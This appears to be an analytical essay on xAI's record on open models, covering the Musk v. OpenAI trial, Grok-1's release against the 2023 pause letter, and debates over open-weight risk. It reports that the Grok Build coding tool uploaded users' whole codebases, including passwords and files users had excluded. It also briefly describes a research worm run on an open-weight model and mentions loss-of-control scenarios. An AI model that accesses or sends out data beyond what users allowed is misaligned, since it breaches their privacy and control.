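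xAI did open something in July 2026, though it was not a model. Grok Build is a tool that lets Grok write and edit code on a programmer's computer. That month the researcher Tinh Dang reported that it was uploading users' entire code collections to the company's storage, including passwords and files that users had told it not to touch. Musk promised to delete the data. He also pledged to open the whole codebase of X, as Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*, reported on 15 July, and the next day the company published Grok Build's code under an Apache licence.

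This was a substantial release. Willison counted 844,530 lines of code, nearly all of it the company's own, and programmers can now check what the tool sends and connect it to a different model. The code was published all at once without its history, so nobody outside can see how the uploading came about. The timing also resembles that of the Grok-1 release. Musk was accused of hypocrisy in 2024 and of a breach of privacy in 2026, and both times he published something that helped to answer the accusation. Grok 3 is still closed, and releasing it would answer only the complaint that it is late.

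In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool, for about $60 billion. After a report by two House of Representatives committees criticized the use of Chinese models in products like Cursor, Musk responded on X in November, "We aren't serving open source models." He was talking about Cursor, though the remark could be read as a rejection of open models altogether, and he did not mention plans for Grok. Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* pointed out that Cursor was offering Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, and had built its own Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. Musk may have been right that the Chinese models were not open source in the strict sense, but he had not applied that standard to Grok-1. The episode also shows his companies profiting from other people's open weights while withholding their own. The same month Clément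 Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appealed for Grok to be opened.

### The trial

Musk withdrew the original suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. The new case reached a jury in Oakland at the end of April 2026, and Musk was the first witness. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it.

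William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told the jury in his opening statement that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything or stay a nonprofit forever. Savitt said Musk's concern was winning the AI race, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When he cross-examined Musk, he returned to the "Yup" and then asked whether xAI had open-sourced its own advanced versions of Grok. Musk answered, "No, but it will."

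Musk conceded the fact under oath and said the models would be opened, but he gave no date. Grok 3 was already about two months overdue by his own timetable. More than seven months later, xAI still has not published any of the models Savitt asked about. By saying they would be opened, Musk also gave up the defence, which Sutskever's email would have supported, that advanced models are too dangerous to publish and that he had thought so since 2016. That defence would have made it hard for him to object to OpenAI's secrecy.

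The jury never had to weigh any of this. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explained that their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. OpenAI (2025) had already argued in an October 2025 motion that a three-year limit barred his fraud claims.

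The jury ruled only on the deadline and did not judge anyone's motives. Savitt was therefore wrong to tell reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was "hypocritical" (Michigan Public, 2026). University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* explains that a verdict on a time limit is about when a court can hear a complaint, and leaves open whether the complaint was right.

The verdict gives the tactical reading some indirect support. Musk filed the suit in August 2024, so a three-year limit reaches back to August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and well before xAI. If the jurors were right, Musk had reason enough to sue by then and waited until he owned a competitor. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known of the for-profit plans and supported them, and went to court only when OpenAI had become a serious rival to xAI.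 Musk responded on X that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and "The only question is WHEN they did it!" (The Decoder, 2026).

By the time of the trial, openness had become a side issue. The claims before the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk wanted damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board, and an end to the company's for-profit status. None of these remedies would have made OpenAI's weights public.

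Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested the appeal would be hard to win, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December. Even a successful appeal would probably depend on when Musk should have known that OpenAI had changed, which is unrelated to why he released Grok-1.

xAI's internal messages from early 2024 would be better evidence on that question. If its engineers were already preparing the weights and accompanying code for publication in January, the lawsuit at most sped up the release. If nobody had mentioned a release before OpenAI published the emails on 5 March, it would be hard to see Grok-1 as anything but a reply. Without those messages, the best evidence would be xAI publishing Grok 3 under Apache 2.0 in a month with no lawsuit or apology from Musk.

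## The case that the release broke with the caution of the pause letter

xAI published Grok-1 five days before the first anniversary of the pause letter. People who see the release as a retreat from the letter have two complaints about Musk, that he built the model and that he then gave it away. The text of the letter bears mostly on the first.

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key company. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. These were to ensure that any system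 following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter does not address whether companies should publish weights. The closest it comes is a call for technology to "track model leaks", made in the same month that the weights of Meta's LLaMA spread well beyond the researchers they were meant for. A deliberate release differs from a leak, but the weights are equally hard to recover after either.

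### Grok-1 against the letter's wording

The six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended on 22 September 2023, though no major laboratory announced one. On 3 November, xAI wrote that it had developed Grok-1 "over the last four months", which puts the start of the work in early July. About eleven weeks of that work therefore fell within the period when Musk had wanted others to stop.

He had wanted them to stop only above the level of GPT-4, though, and by xAI's own figures Grok-1 did not reach it.

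| Test | Subject | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | Word problems in school mathematics | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python programs | 63.2% | 67% |
| MATH | Harder school mathematics | 23.9% | 42.5% |

Only the programming scores are close. All four tests are on the web, and xAI could not rule out that Grok-1 had trained on them, so its staff also hand-marked the models' answers to a Hungarian school-leaving mathematics exam published after xAI had collected its training data. Grok-1 got 59% and GPT-4 got 68%.

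Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests a different measure of a model's power, the total computation used to train it. Grok-1 falls short of GPT-4 on that measure too, since xAI itself attributed GPT-4's lead to its "significantly larger amount of training data and compute resources". The institute added that its call concerned "a very small pool of actors" who could train such models. In the summer of 2023 xAI had no product and was not yet one of them. Training Grok-1 did not breach the letter's terms, even if one treats Musk's signature as a promise to keep them himself.

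### Joining the race

Musk's actions are harder to reconcile with the letter's purpose. The institute wanted companies to step back from a "dangerous race" towards ever-larger models, and Musk joined that race with a new company. xAI called Grok-1 "our frontier LLM" and wrote in the same post that it was preparing training runs on tens of thousands of processors.

The institute believed that the leading laboratories would like to pause but kept going because they feared their competitors. A rich new competitor adds to that fear well before it leads on any test. Grok-1 taken alone can fairly be defended on the grounds that a company still catching up doesn't move the frontier, but that defence doesn't address the added competition.

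At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed, according to The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

The dates suggest that Musk signed the letter after he incorporated xAI, although The Verge wrote that he signed shortly before. He incorporated the company in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. The institute circulated the text privately before publishing it, so he could have signed before incorporating xAI, but only if he did so almost two weeks before the letter's date. If he signed around the time of publication, he already owned an AI company when he asked the others to stop.

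Musk's answer to Savitt was accurate, because the signatories took on no obligation. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with a few experts, and the other signatories first learned of it when asked to sign, so Musk probably did not pick GPT-4 as the threshold to suit his start-up. But Savitt had asked about disclosure, and readers of the letter would have wanted to know that one of its most famous signatories was about to start training models. If Musk hoped to use the pause to catch up, six months was too short. The institute had predicted that countries that were behind could not catch up in that time, and after four months of work xAI was still well short of GPT-4.

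The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, also saw the tension. While deciding how much witnesses could tell the jury about AI safety, she told Musk's side that despite the risks he was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". She said people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). She made no finding about his sincerity.

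### What publishing the weights changed

By publishing the weights, xAI gave up its control over how people used the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can stop handing out new copies of a model but cannot revoke existing ones, and by default cannot see how people use them. xAI distributed Grok-1 as a torrent, as Willison noted, so people who had parts of the file passed them directly to others, and xAI would have had difficulty stopping even new copies.

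Safety researchers also object that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. xAI released Grok-1 as a base model with no safeguards to remove, although the company had said at Grok's launch that it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use".

xAI published no risk assessment with the weights. xAI used its release post to describe the model's size, design, training stage and licence, and the accompanying instructions were technical. Less than three weeks earlier Kapoor and colleagues had recommended that developers of open models state which safety measures they had taken and which they were leaving to the people who build on the model. xAI did neither. The pause letter set a much higher bar, since it wanted developers of powerful systems to be confident beforehand that the risks were manageable, and to justify that confidence.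 xAI could have argued that Grok-1 was too weak to count as powerful. It would have taken a page, and the company did not write it. This is a clearer departure from the letter than anything in the training of the model.

Few people who work on AI safety seem to have objected to the release of Grok-1. The Future of Life Institute, the obvious group to object, appears to have made no statement about it. Its *FLI Response to NIST Request for Information* (2024) includes advice on "open" models, but the institute published it on 21 February, before Musk had announced a release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examined the general risks of open release, but it came out in the month of Grok's debut, so it was not a response to the release either. The Vector Institute engineers who measured Grok-1's toxicity came closest to an outside safety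 test, but they were more struck by how little the model could do for its size. Specialists may have thought Grok-1 harmless, or they may have been busy with stronger models.

### What Grok-1 added to existing risks

There were good reasons to think the release of Grok-1 harmless. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an open model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, web search or other tools. For example, a model that can describe a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

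To estimate marginal risk, they propose working through six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the harm worse.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that in most cases the research was too limited to tell whether the risks were low.

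They worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use them easily, and some ran on a phone.

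Grok-1 had none of the features that made the image models dangerous. It produced only text, needed an expensive server and did no better than Mixtral, so scammers, like other users, had little reason to choose it.

This is a strong reply to the worry about misuse, but it doesn't fully answer the letter, which also warned of "loss of control of our civilization". Kapoor and colleagues explicitly left AI takeover scenarios out of their analysis, and they acknowledged that their framework cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. The better defence on loss of control is that Grok-1 was too weak to escape anyone's control, since it failed three-quarters of a set of school mathematics problems.

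Judging every release by its marginal risk can also let the total risk become large without anyone having decided to accept it. Each company compares its model with those already available, and each release adds only a little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Its remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk first and measure each release against that. The case for Grok-1 has this weakness because it relies on Llama 2 and Mixtral already being available, and the next company could cite Grok-1 in the same way.

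### Musk's record on regulation

Musk can also say that he has long asked for someone other than the companies to enforce caution. On 1 November 2023, two days before xAI presented Grok, he called at the British government's AI safety summit for a "third-party referee" to watch the leading companies and raise the alarm if necessary.

In August 2024, Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and submit to yearly outside audits, requirements close to those the pause letter proposed. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Musk supported the bill even though it would probably have covered Grok 3 because of the model's size, and xAI was then building the computing cluster for it.

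A person can consistently want a rule that slows everyone down and refuse to slow down alone. The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) found that, without independent oversight, companies could not resist cutting corners on safety for profit, which is a reason to want such a rule.

The argument excuses xAI for not pausing, but not for skipping precautions that would hardly have slowed it down. In Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other laboratories promised to disclose what their models could do and how they assessed the risks. In July 2025, days after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI hadn't published any for earlier versions either, and that it did not answer the magazine's questions. xAI published a short safety document for Grok 4 in August.

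### The same dispute over stronger models

Grok-1 was too weak and needed too much hardware to be dangerous, but neither limit protects people from open models as strong as China's Kimi K3, and much smaller models have become useful to attackers. In his AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a prototype computer worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. The researchers ran the worm on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single A100 GPU, whereas Grok-1 needed eight. Because the worm didn't rely on any company's servers, no company could have noticed it or cut it off.

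The worm was a research experiment with purpose-built tools, and doesn't show that criminals are doing the same. But it makes a 2024 finding about software flaws less reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues knew then of no malicious user who had automated the search for flaws with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to such tools than attackers.

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights concede much of the safety objection. The text published by Microsoft accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. The signatories still oppose restrictions. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. SpaceX was not among the first signatories but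 has since joined them.

This puts Musk's company at odds with the pause letter he signed in 2023, which required developers to show that a powerful system was safe before building it. SpaceX and the other signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which leaves it to critics to show that a model is dangerous. He could hold both views if he applied the first to the most powerful models and the second to the rest, but he would then have to say which models count as the most powerful.

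Anthropic has proposed drawing the line with mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In a statement written three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that the company had ever sought a ban. Amodei disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones, but its proposal exempts less capable models and would surely have exempted Grok-1.

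Mistral's objection is about who gets to decide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral, responding to a company survey by the Future of Life Institute, warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The pause letter expressed a similar worry, saying that decisions about such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Once a model's weights are open, its maker no longer decides how it is used. But the decision to release Grok-1 was Musk's, and nobody can now reverse it.

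Slowing AI development is under discussion again. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies publicly asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a September antitrust suit accusing the four companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, of coordinating to slow AI development. The accusation is unproven, but competitors who agreed among themselves to a pause like the one Musk endorsed in 2023 could expect a similar suit.
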